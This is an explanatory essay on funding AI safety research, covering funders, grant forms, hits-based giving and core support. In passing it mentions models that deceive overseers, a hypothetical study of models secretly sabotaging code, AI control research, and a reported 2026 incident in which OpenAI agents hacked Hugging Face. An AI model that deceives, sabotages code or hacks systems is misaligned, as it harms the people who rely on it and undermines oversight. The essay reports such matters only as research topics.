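# How AI safety research is funded: tolerance of failure, core support and results that are hard to measure

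## Who pays for AI safety research, and what forms a grant can take

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it is technical, such as testing whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, looking for ways to catch a model that deceives the people overseeing it, or designing training methods that make a system behave as its makers intend. Funders usually also include security, such as guarding a model's files against theft, and field-building, which means training people and setting up the organisations they will work in. The larger funders are concerned with extreme harms. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay by Berger and Oehlsen on the strategy of the field's largest funder, lists the misuse of AI for bioweapons or authoritarian control, the loss of human control over AI agents, and change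 so rapid that it strains institutions and threatens global security.

The purpose of AI safety research is to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can observe how much each grant contributes to that. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of a disaster from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. That could be worth a great deal of money, but nobody could confirm it from the outcome. If no disaster comes, that was the most likely result anyway, and if one does come, the grant may still have been a good one. A funder would like to know the grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. A funder of malaria nets can estimate this by comparing villages that received nets with similar villages that did not, but an AI safety funder has no second world to use as a comparison.

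Funders therefore rely on proxy measures, observable things used in place of the outcome that matters. Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less useful for causes whose final goal is very hard to measure, such as reducing the probability of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism. For these causes it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. The successes that Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists are mostly proxies of this kind. Evaluators use Cybench, a test of hacking ability whose development Coefficient Giving supported, on new models before release. More than 4,500 people have taken courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. MATS, a research programme for newcomers to the field, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work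 in AI safety and security. But people who apply to MATS tend to want such work already, so some of the 80 percent would have entered the field anyway, and a job in the field does not in itself show that the risk of catastrophe is lower.

### The main funders at the end of 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, makes grants and advises donors across more than a dozen causes. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded AI safety since 2015. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

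These amounts are commitments, which can cover several years of spending. The 2026 grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, received a single grant of $160 million. Much of the $1 billion will presumably be spent on salaries and computers only in 2027 or later.

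An outsider who compiled a guide to funders for grant seekers arrived at a different figure for 2025, about $400 million, by adding up the grants that Coefficient Giving had published under two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. Those funds do not cover the same range of work as the organisation's own total, which counts technical safety, security and field-building, and the compiler could not count unpublished grants. The organisation's own series is better for measuring growth over time because it applies one definition to all three years.

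Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give and also runs some funds of its own. Its staff say it directed more than $50 million in 2025, but that figure covers catastrophic risks as a whole, so some of the money probably went to work on nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to Longview's page *Frontier AI Fund*, its private fund for AI raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025.

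The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for one main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million for that year's round. About 86 percent went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside breakdown that classified recipients based on their websites. The fund's totals vary widely. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* list $2 million for the late 2019 round, roughly $42 million over two rounds in 2023 (including $9.6 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants), and about $24 million over two rounds in 2024. For 2026 the fund planned to give between $20 million and $40 million.

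Two smaller funders support people the large ones tend to miss. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million in 27 AI safety grants in 2025, focusing on academic research. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It gives around $3 million a year by an outside estimate, but has not published a payout report for a long time.

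Governments also pay for AI safety research, though on a modest scale if the British case is typical. The UK government's AI Security Institute created a research fund called the Alignment Project, which had more than £27 million in total support according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Some of this is private money, including OpenAI's $7.5 million. A typical project receives between £50,000 and £1 million. AI companies have also pooled money directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million, set up in late 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners.

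The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that received 26 percent of OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, is the hardest funder to classify. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued that stake at around $130 billion in March 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relayed a higher figure from the New York Times in December. Yet the foundation paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to tax data reported by Observer. In March 2026 it announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, and by August it said it was well on its way. That sum also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. The part closest to AI safety is the foundation's AI resilience programme. Zaremba, who heads the programme, writes in *Resilience in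 the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He divides its work among four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models, but he does not say how much of the money goes to model safety.

By these figures, the field depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which in 2025 committed about three and a half times as much as Longview, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and the Long-Term Future Fund combined. The ratio is rough, because the funders' scopes differ and money that one passes to another can be counted twice. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving described its share of the field as concentrated and hoped that others would correct its blind spots. It also estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate risk in 2023 (some $9 billion to $15 billion) as on AI safety and security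 in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, well above the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for its own technical, security and field-building work that year, so the estimate must include much other spending. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for a possible influx of new donors.

### What a grant has to settle

Every funder has to settle what a grant is for, how long it lasts, when to pay out the money, who makes the decision and what the grantee reports back.

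Core support, also called general operating support or unrestricted support, is money that an organisation may spend on its work as it judges best. A project grant may be spent only on a described piece of work. Project grants often follow a request for proposals, a public call in which a funder names the topics it wants and invites applications. Berger and Oehlsen mention one of $40 million for technical safety. Some grants fall between the two forms. Nearly every entry in SFF's 2025 list is labelled "General support", but some of these grants limit where the money can go. Cornell University's $170,000 is for general support of one researcher's laboratory, so the laboratory can choose its work but Cornell cannot move the money elsewhere.

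The length of a grant matters most for hiring, since an organisation with one year's money cannot safely offer anyone a three-year post. The timing of payment matters for the same reason. A funder can pay everything at the start or hold part back until the grantee reaches a milestone, which is a result agreed in advance. Payment can also depend on conditions outside the research, as with matching pledges, which the donor pays only as other people give. In 2025 SFF made $9.7 million of its recommendations as matching pledges. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, $1.39 million of a recommended $1.61 million took this form.

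Funders vary widely in who decides on grants. At Coefficient Giving a typical grant now needs the active approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation, after which at least two team members must consider the opportunity exceptional before Longview recommends it to a donor. SFF had twelve evaluators in 2025, and an algorithm combined their valuations before Tallinn made final adjustments.

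Reporting can be a set of accounts, a conversation or nothing at all. Longview includes quantitative predictions in its recommendation to the donor. At later check-ins, its staff ask whether the grant made the world better, how it compared with expectations and whether they would make it again. A renewal requires a new investigation. This kind of reporting lets a funder learn from a grant without making payment depend on the result.

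### One team, two contracts

An invented case shows how much these terms matter. Three researchers study whether one AI model can catch another that secretly sabotages computer code. Salaries, rent and computing cost them $500,000 a year, and a funder offers $1 million for two years. The offer could take either of these forms:

| | Core contract | Project contract |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The team's research in general | A test set of 500 sabotage attempts, then a published detection rate |
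| Payment | $1 million on signing | $400,000 on signing, $300,000 for the test set (due in month 8), $300,000 for the published results (due in month 15) |
| Decision | One grant officer, mainly on the team's past work | A panel that scores the proposal against written criteria |
| Reporting | A letter and a call each year | A report and accounts at each milestone |

In month five a company releases a model that sabotages code in ways the 500 examples do not cover. Under the core contract, the researchers drop the test set, start on the new problem the same week and explain the change in their next letter. Under the project contract, they must ask the funder to change the milestone. If the answer is slow, they have a reason to finish a test set they no longer think is useful, because $300,000 depends on it. They spend $500,000 a year, so the first payment lasts a little over nine and a half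 months, and if the milestone slips by seven weeks they can no longer pay salaries.

Suppose instead that the field doesn't change but the team drifts. The researchers quarrel, two of them work on side interests, and by month eight there is no test set. The project funder notices, stops paying and still has $600,000 for someone else. The core funder has already paid the full $1 million and may hear of the trouble only in a letter from the researchers themselves. The project contract protects the funder against a bad team, but it lacks the core contract's protection for a team whose plan turns out to be bad. Which protection matters more depends on how often plans become outdated in this field compared with how often teams fail, and on whether the funder could have spotted the weak team before signing. Under either contract, the funder has to judge the work by a proxy, either a published detection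 rate or its own opinion of two years' work.

### Four views of how to give

There are four competing views of how funders should give grants. Supporters of hits-based giving would choose grants for the expected value of the whole portfolio and accept that most may fail if a few succeed greatly. Advocates of core support want funders to find good organisations and let them decide how to spend the money. Others would have funders pay for defined projects by milestone and judge them against written criteria, so that applicants know the rules and money stops when work stops. A fourth group distrusts any single judge and would spread decisions among many people. A funder can combine these views, as SFF does when it uses a dozen evaluators to hand out general support. The views differ on questions of fact that evidence can help settle. If researchers do better work on looser terms, milestones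 do more harm than good. If nobody can tell in advance which research will succeed, careful selection is less useful, and it makes more sense to back many attempts or consult many judges. Milestones and written criteria work only if someone can measure results well enough to act on them, which is doubtful when success means that a disaster did not happen. People also disagree about how fast to give out money and how many years of funding to promise, in a field where a plan can be out of date within months.

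## The case for accepting many failures

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for hits-based giving in *Hits-based giving* (2016), while he was running Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work with a more than 90 percent chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. He also suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, and that a small number of enormous successes make up for the rest.

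### Karnofsky's argument

The expected value of a grant is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he counts them as equally promising. This removes a reason to avoid risky grants, but the case for seeking them depends on Karnofsky's further claim that the best opportunities open to a philanthropist are often unlikely to succeed.

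Karnofsky supports the claim mainly with history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries, which many people regard as the start of the Green Revolution. By one popular estimate, the Green Revolution saved over a billion people from starvation. According to Jonathan Eig's history of the contraceptive pill, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on it. Karnofsky also cites the donors behind the American conservative legal movement, who paid for long-term work though they could not predict whether it would succeed. He chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. A portfolio with one such success and many failures of similar size would still have achieved a great deal per dollar.

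Karnofsky picked cases that had succeeded, which weakens this evidence. He concedes in a footnote that survivorship bias is possible, but argues that these donors would have been on fairly short lists of prominent philanthropists in their fields even before they made the gifts. This gives some reason to think that large successes are not extremely rare among major donors. But the argument depends on how many grants fail for each one that succeeds, and his reply doesn't establish that.

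Even a well-documented success can be hard to credit to a grant. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, gives an example in a 2020 post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that reported in 1991 on the danger of loose nuclear weapons in the disintegrating Soviet Union. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who soon introduced a law that paid for the elimination of more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect". But Carter, whom Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, said that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The foundations may have made the law possible or only helped along something that was going to happen anyway.

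Karnofsky gives two other reasons to expect risky philanthropy to be worthwhile. Philanthropists are better placed than companies or governments to support unproven ideas, because they do not have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. He also compares philanthropy with venture capital, where investors expect most of their return from a few companies.

A funder therefore has to drop any rule that would have excluded the largest successes, even if it is a good rule elsewhere. Karnofsky does not require strong evidence, because gathering it takes sustained, well-funded work, and an idea with strong evidence behind it has usually found other funders already. He does not defer to experts either, since funding the early work that eventually changes expert opinion would itself be a hit, though he would worry if no expert agreed with him. He also accepts controversy and grants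 that staff cannot fully justify in writing.

Karnofsky's most uncomfortable conclusion was that he should not avoid grants that involved conflicts of interest. He lived with and befriended people who shared his interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Barring friends from advising him or applying for money would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He proposed instead to disclose such connections and look hard for opposing views.

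Without many of the usual safeguards, a funder relies mostly on judgement to tell good bets from unrealistic ones. Karnofsky looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and considers the best and worst plausible results of each project. He wants staff who know a subject deeply, or who trust someone who does. He also wants as few people as possible to make each decision, because compromise among many people tends to produce defensible grants but rarely extraordinary ones. His ideal grantee is a strong leader whose approach few others appreciate, funded with few or no conditions. Some of this was still an aspiration in 2016, because every grant needed formal approval from both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna.

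### The arithmetic

A funder could make twenty grants of $1 million, each with a 5 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 95 percent chance of producing nothing. Each grant has an expected value of 5 units, so the twenty together have an expected value of 100. Twenty safe grants that each produce 2 units for certain are worth 40. The risky portfolio is two and a half times as good on average, but even if the funder's estimates are all correct, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that every grant fails and the $20 million produces nothing.

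| Chance that each risky grant succeeds | Expected value of twenty risky grants | Value of twenty safe grants | Chance that all twenty risky grants fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 36% |
| 2% | 40 | 40 | 67% |
| 1% | 20 | 40 | 82% |

A risky grant is the better choice when its probability of success times the value of success exceeds the value of the safe grant. In this example, the two portfolios have equal expected value if the chance of success is 2 percent, and the risky one is worth half as much as the safe one if the chance is 1 percent. The case for hits-based giving can therefore depend on whether the chance is 5 percent or 1 percent, and nobody can directly measure the chance that a new line of research will prevent a catastrophe. The value of 100 units for a success is also a guess, and reducing it to 50 would halve the expected value, just as halving the probability would.

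A funder that misjudges its chance of success will learn this slowly from its results. Suppose it begins by thinking that success rates of 5 percent and 1 percent are equally plausible, and then all twenty grants fail. That result is a little over twice as likely under the lower rate, so the funder should now be only about 70 percent confident in the lower rate. After a hundred straight failures, it should be about 98 percent confident. But a small fund may take a long time to make a hundred grants, and the calculation assumes that the funder would recognise a success.

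Making more grants protects a funder against bad luck. With 59 grants at 5 percent each, the chance of at least one success passes 95 percent. This works only if the grants succeed or fail independently, and grants in one field often share assumptions. Suppose all twenty grants depend on the same assumption about the way dangerous AI systems will work, and the assumption has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each grant has a 10 percent chance of success, and if it is wrong, none can succeed. Each grant's overall chance is still 5 percent and the portfolio's expected value is still 100, but the chance that every grant fails rises from 36 percent to 56 percent.

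### How AI safety funders apply it

One way to reduce shared risk is to fund people who disagree with each other. Berger and Oehlsen describe this as a deliberate part of Coefficient Giving's approach. In the early years its staff were unsure which measures would help, so they let grantees pursue the work those grantees found promising, and ended up supporting groups with conflicting views of both the risks and the remedies. Later it funded researchers who found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. It also funded RAND, a policy research organisation, which found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. In an essay contest, it gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged Coefficient Giving's thinking.

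Coefficient Giving has also moved towards Karnofsky's ideal of few decision makers, since a typical grant now needs one approval besides the investigator's. But the size of its largest grants makes its portfolio less like the one in the table. The $160 million for Resolution is about 16 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A grant that large may well be the best use of the money, but it makes the year's result depend much more on one organisation.

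The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team previously worked on grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, adopts the idea by name. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares its approach to that of a venture capital firm. It gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore, but that could have an outsized effect if one of them took it up. The fund also values what it learns from a grant. Its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical of this kind of public communication, partly to find out whether the videos would work. The team now considers this one of its better grants and notes that the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of new people, though audience size is only a proxy measure. If a failed grant teaches the funder something useful, its value is slightly above the zero assigned to failures in the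 table.

The fund's voting rule is less consistent with hits-based giving. Its managers score each application from -5 to +5, and the average must exceed a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. If one manager gives an application 5 and three others give it 1, the average is 2 and the fund turns it down, while an application that all four score at 3.5 passes. The rule favours moderate agreement over one person's strong conviction, which is what Karnofsky warned against. Its advantage is that a manager who expects a grant to do harm can pull the average down with a negative score.

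### A portfolio whose results could be counted

The best evidence that a few grants can produce most of the benefit comes from development aid, where people can count how many farmers or patients an innovation has reached. In 2010, the economist Michael Kremer helped the US Agency for International Development (USAID) start Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) to fund new ways of helping people in poor countries. DIV gave up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a rigorous test and up to $15 million to expand something that had already worked.

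Kremer, Gallant and colleagues (2021), in *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?*, studied DIV's early portfolio of 43 awards to 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012. They calculated that each dollar spent had produced at least $17 in social benefits. The underlying figures are in Kremer's slides, *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (2023). The portfolio cost $16 million in 2010 dollars, including administration, and five of the innovations produced $281 million in net benefits up to 2019.

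Kremer and his co-authors estimated the benefits of only five of the 41 innovations: affordable glasses, software for community health workers, road safety stickers, dispensers for treating water and a digital system for monitoring attendance. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, nine innovations had reached more than a million people, and these five were the ones among them with good data on impact. The researchers compared the benefits of the five with the cost of the entire portfolio, which counts the other 36 as worth nothing. The result is a lower bound as long as those 36 did no net harm.

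The glasses are an example of how the benefits were calculated. DIV had invested $430,000 in glasses for people whose close vision had weakened with age. A trial found that tea pickers who received glasses became 22 percent more productive, and Kremer cautiously assumed half that gain. By then, 6.8 million pairs had been distributed in 43 countries. DIV had supplied 5 percent of the money invested in developing the innovation, so he credited it with 5 percent of the benefits, or $31.8 million. Using the same method, he credited DIV with $2.6 million in benefits from the road safety stickers, which encouraged safer driving in Kenyan minibuses.

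That leaves about $247 million for the other three innovations. Three of the 41 account for about 88 percent of the benefits that the study counted, though their share of all benefits must be lower if some of the uncounted projects also helped. According to *Donor Funding Models for Innovation*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, an earlier version of the study found a similar skew in the number of people reached, with 10 of the 41 innovations probably accounting for 95 percent of the 55 million people. Even without the top three, the glasses and stickers alone would have covered the cost of the whole portfolio about twice over.

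The study's main weakness is how it assigns credit. Giving each investor a share of the benefits avoids double counting but, as Kremer acknowledges in his slides, does not show what would have happened without that investor. DIV made little difference to the glasses project if somebody else would have supplied its share of the money, but 5 percent is far too low if the project would have collapsed without DIV. Kremer also discloses that he was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations.

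Kremer later gave a higher ratio, 39 to 1, in a talk recorded in Center for Global Development's *Scaling Evidence-Based Policy Innovation* (2025). He based it on data up to 2024 and a projection to 2030, and called it very preliminary. It leaves out a deworming programme in India that reached far more people, because that programme grew through DIV's influence on the rest of USAID. The Global Innovation Fund, which USAID and the British government launched on a similar model, applied Kremer's method to its own first 38 investments. CSIS reports that seven had reached a million people, and the fund estimated that five had already produced $53 million in benefits. The same skew appeared in both funds, though they are not fully independent tests because they share origins and a method.

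AI safety research might have skewed results for a similar reason. DIV's most valuable projects spread to millions of users, and a good method for detecting deception in AI models could in principle spread to every developer. But DIV was much more careful than Karnofsky's principles require, and it could afford many failures because it kept most of them small. USAID (2022) reports 252 awards from 11,762 applications, a success rate of about 2 percent. The 24 pilots in the early portfolio cost $2.4 million altogether, around an eighth of the value of the awards. DIV gave large sums only to innovations with rigorous evidence, or with good evidence that they could succeed commercially.

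DIV's record is also a reason to consider evidence from the start. According to the Center for Global Development, innovations were more likely to reach more than a million people if they had prior evidence of impact and active researcher involvement. The IMF's *Economics and Innovation* (2024) reports that 36 percent of awards to teams that included development economists reached that scale, against 6 percent of the others. Kremer warns against reading this as cause and effect. There were only 43 awards, and economists may simply have joined the more promising projects. Still, DIV's results support accepting a high rate of failure much more clearly than they support making large grants without evidence. The results also appealed to Coefficient Giving, which already believed in accepting many failures for a few large successes. Devex reports that it provided the anchor funding for the independent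 DIV Fund, which some of DIV's former leaders started in 2026 after USAID's dismantling closed DIV.

### Whether "hits" can excuse any failure

A funder who expects nine grants in ten to fail can explain away almost any record by saying that a success may still come. A grant officer who has poor judgement, or who gives money to friends, can use the same defence. Critics would struggle to prove either fault because, as the arithmetic above shows, twenty failures in a row are unremarkable even when the funder estimated every grant's odds correctly.

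Karnofsky answers by distinguishing a hits-based mentality from arrogance. An arrogant funder is certain of being right, jumps to conclusions on limited information and, at worst, deceives or coerces people for the sake of the cause. A good hits-based funder admits doubt, works hard to understand the case against an idea and keeps to ordinary ethics. Outsiders can check some of this, such as whether a funder publishes its doubts about a grant. These standards make abuse easier to spot, but they don't show that the grants are good, because a funder can be humble, well read and honest and still choose badly.

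A more direct test is to count the hits. Months after the essay appeared, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to do this in *How many hits does hits-based giving get* and offered $1,500 to have it carried out. He found the approach plausible but wanted to know how often it worked. Such a count means little unless the funder writes down before each grant what would qualify as a hit and how likely it is. Longview already includes quantitative predictions in its recommendations. If a funder made a hundred independent grants and gave each a 5 percent chance of success, it should expect about five hits. Bad luck would be an unlikely explanation for seeing none, because the chance of that would be less than 1 percent.

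DIV could run this kind of test because it knew what to count. An AI safety funder that wants to count hits has to pick a proxy, as when Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets to make grants from, claims its early grant to the research group Timaeus as a success. A funder can make excuses for itself by choosing a generous proxy, but it can at least choose the proxy before it sees the result. The objection is serious against funders who keep no such record, and much weaker against those who do.

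### Grants that do harm

In the table above, a grant has no effect at worst. Venture capital investors face a similar limit, since they can lose only the money they invest. But a bad grant in AI safety can leave the world worse off, as the ARM Fund points out. Its managers are especially worried about work that speeds up AI progress, which leaves less time to prepare, and about "safety-washing", which makes a dangerous product look responsible.

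Open Philanthropy gave an example in a 2020 post. A $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing has an expected value of 40. If the grant instead has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40 percent chance of producing nothing, it is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected value falls to 20. Each expected unit of benefit then costs $50,000 instead of $25,000.

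The effect is more severe when success is unlikely. If each of the twenty risky grants had a 3 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm as well as a 5 percent chance of doing 100 units of good, its expected value would fall from 5 to 2, the same as a safe grant. If the chance of harm were also 5 percent, the portfolio's expected value would be zero. A funder who can barely tell a 5 percent chance of success from a 1 percent chance must also estimate a similarly small chance of harm.

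Muehlhauser thought this problem was more common in AI governance than in technical research, because people often cannot tell whether a policy goal is good or bad. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or it might shift development to countries with lower standards. When he and his colleagues could not tell whether a goal would help or harm, they often gave it a lower priority. So even a funder committed to hits-based giving turns down some long shots with enormous potential.

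The best-known dispute about harm from AI safety funding concerns Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million in general support over three years. It said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the research the money would pay for. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with another director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy reasoned that OpenAI might one day build extremely powerful AI, and that people worried about the risks should have some influence over how it did so. In its 2020 list of grants, Open Philanthropy guessed that between 35 and 90 percent of the money had effectively supported AI governance.

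OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 intensified competition among AI companies. A year later the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Critics of the grant say that Open Philanthropy gave money and a reputation for safety to a company that went on to intensify that competition. They also see the events of 2023 as evidence that seats on the board gave little control.

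Defenders reply that OpenAI started with pledges of $1 billion and would probably have developed much the same way without Open Philanthropy. They say the grant gave safety-minded people a voice at the laboratory in its early years. For example, OpenAI's safety researchers did important early work on training models with human feedback, although the same technique later helped make chatbots commercially successful.

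If the defenders are right that the money made little difference to OpenAI's growth, the direct harm was small, but most of the benefit must then have come from Karnofsky's influence on the board. Anyone who credits that influence with improving safety should also consider whether his presence made OpenAI more attractive to researchers and the public. The size of either effect is a matter of judgement, because nobody can know what would have happened after 2017 without the grant. The case does show that the worst plausible outcome deserved as much attention as the best. Spreading money across many small grants protects a funder when some of them fail, but it helps little if one grant contributes to the catastrophe that the others are meant to prevent.

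## The case for funding organisations without earmarks

The $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI was core support, and Karnofsky's ideal was to fund strong leaders with few or no conditions. But funders who tolerate little failure, and so want only safe, well-run grantees, might also think those grantees should decide how to spend the money. Advocates of core support argue that a team knows better than its funder what to do next, that earmarked grants (those tied to a stated use) leave management and reserves unfunded, and that good people will not join an employer whose money runs out with each project.

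### What earmarks cost

A research team learns about its problem every week, but its funder may hear from it only once or twice a year. A plan written into a grant agreement reflects only what both of them knew when they signed. Open Philanthropy's first four grants to Redwood Research, worth $9.42 million, were for general support, as was a later grant of $10.7 million over 18 months. Redwood therefore did not need a funder's permission to change direction. In one early project, Redwood tried to train a language model never to describe an injury when continuing a story. It later turned to AI control, which looks for ways to stop a model from doing serious damage even if the model is trying to.

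Core support also lets a team respond to events. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation, which nobody could have included in a project proposal the year before. Still, Redwood is one of the field's successes, and it would be much harder to list the teams that changed direction and then produced nothing.

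A funder sometimes knows things that a team does not, but it can pass them on as advice and leave the team to decide. A grant officer who has read hundreds of applications may know that another team has already tried an idea. Officers at Coefficient Giving have also encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans, with larger computing budgets and higher salaries, so some teams had presumably underestimated how much money they could get.

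The argument about overheads concerns costs that belong to no single project, such as rent, accounting and management. In *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (2016), the consultancy Bridgespan examined 20 well-known nonprofits and found that these indirect costs ranged from 21 to 89 percent of direct costs, with a median of 40 percent. Many foundations paid only about 15 percent. At the median, a project with $1 million in direct costs needs another $400,000 for overheads. A funder that allows 15 percent pays $150,000 of this, leaving the organisation to find $250,000 elsewhere. A second project on the same terms doubles the gap to $500,000, so an organisation can end up with less money after winning more project grants.

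*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes how the underfunding of overheads persists. Funders expect unrealistically low overheads, so nonprofits cut their spending on management or report less than they spend. Funders then see the low figures and expect the same from other nonprofits.

A funder could solve much of this problem without giving core support, by paying each project's full overheads. Reserves are harder to fund this way, because a project grant's budget covers the cost of the work and seldom leaves anything to save. With savings, the hypothetical team could have kept paying salaries under the project contract even if it reached its milestone late.

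Hiring is especially difficult in AI safety because many of the people nonprofits want could earn far more at an AI company. Resolution, the new alignment laboratory, says its pay is well above nonprofit and academic norms but will not match the shares that leading AI companies offer. A candidate who accepts a lower salary will also want job security, which a five-year grant for one project may provide better than a one-year grant that the organisation can spend on anything.

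### How free the money is in four large grants

A very large grant can still come with tight restrictions, so its size is a poor guide to the recipient's freedom. The four grants below are among the largest in AI safety, and their announced terms differ considerably.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Announced conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research, with a small budget for grants to others | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs |
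| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Scaling up its work | None |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Probably general support | None |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million | A new kind of AI system, with computing in Canada and an office in Berlin | The amount is a maximum |

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. The laboratory aims to find mathematical and experimental grounds for high confidence that very capable AI systems will behave as intended, or evidence of why this is hard. It plans to use AI systems for part of the theoretical work. Of the $160 million from Coefficient Giving, Resolution describes $108 million as a base and $52 million as conditional on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs".

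About a third of the grant is conditional, but the conditions concern the laboratory's size and equipment rather than its findings. If Resolution's main line of theory fails in the first year, its researchers can apparently move to another without losing the base funding or their eligibility for the rest. A milestone contract would have tied the money to a theorem or a published result. The conditions keep Coefficient Giving from paying for researchers Resolution cannot find. They also give Resolution a reason to grow, because if it decided it worked best with a small staff, it might have to give up some of the $52 million.

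Resolution can also pass on a small part of the base as grants. It plans to fund good alignment research elsewhere and services that the whole field uses. Coefficient Giving is therefore trusting it to judge other people's work as well as its own.

Epoch AI's funding appears to have fewer restrictions. Its list of donors, *Funders*, includes a payment of $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving under "General Support" for October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of $68 million, so it is probably the first of three annual payments. Coefficient Giving has also made three smaller grants for named purposes: $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Together these make up about 7 percent of the $47.8 million that Epoch AI lists from Coefficient Giving since 2022,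 and the rest has no stated purpose.

Epoch AI can use this freedom in ways that a safety funder might not choose. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and Epoch is neutral as an organisation. It acknowledges that many of its projects may help to advance AI, and anyone who gives it core support helps to pay for those projects. An earmark often does little to prevent this, because money for one project frees an organisation's other money for the rest. But Epoch gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving, so it would have relatively little other money to move if Coefficient Giving earmarked all its grants to Epoch.

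*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's later account of its work in 2026 gives a figure of more than $70 million for "the next two years". The dates suggest two separate grants, worth over $106 million together, but it is unclear whether the larger sum includes any unspent part of the earlier one. More than $70 million over two years is more than $35 million a year, about five times the annual rate of the $10.7 million grant. Redwood's early grants were for general support, and the new one probably is too, since Coefficient Giving describes its purpose only as enabling Redwood to scale up.

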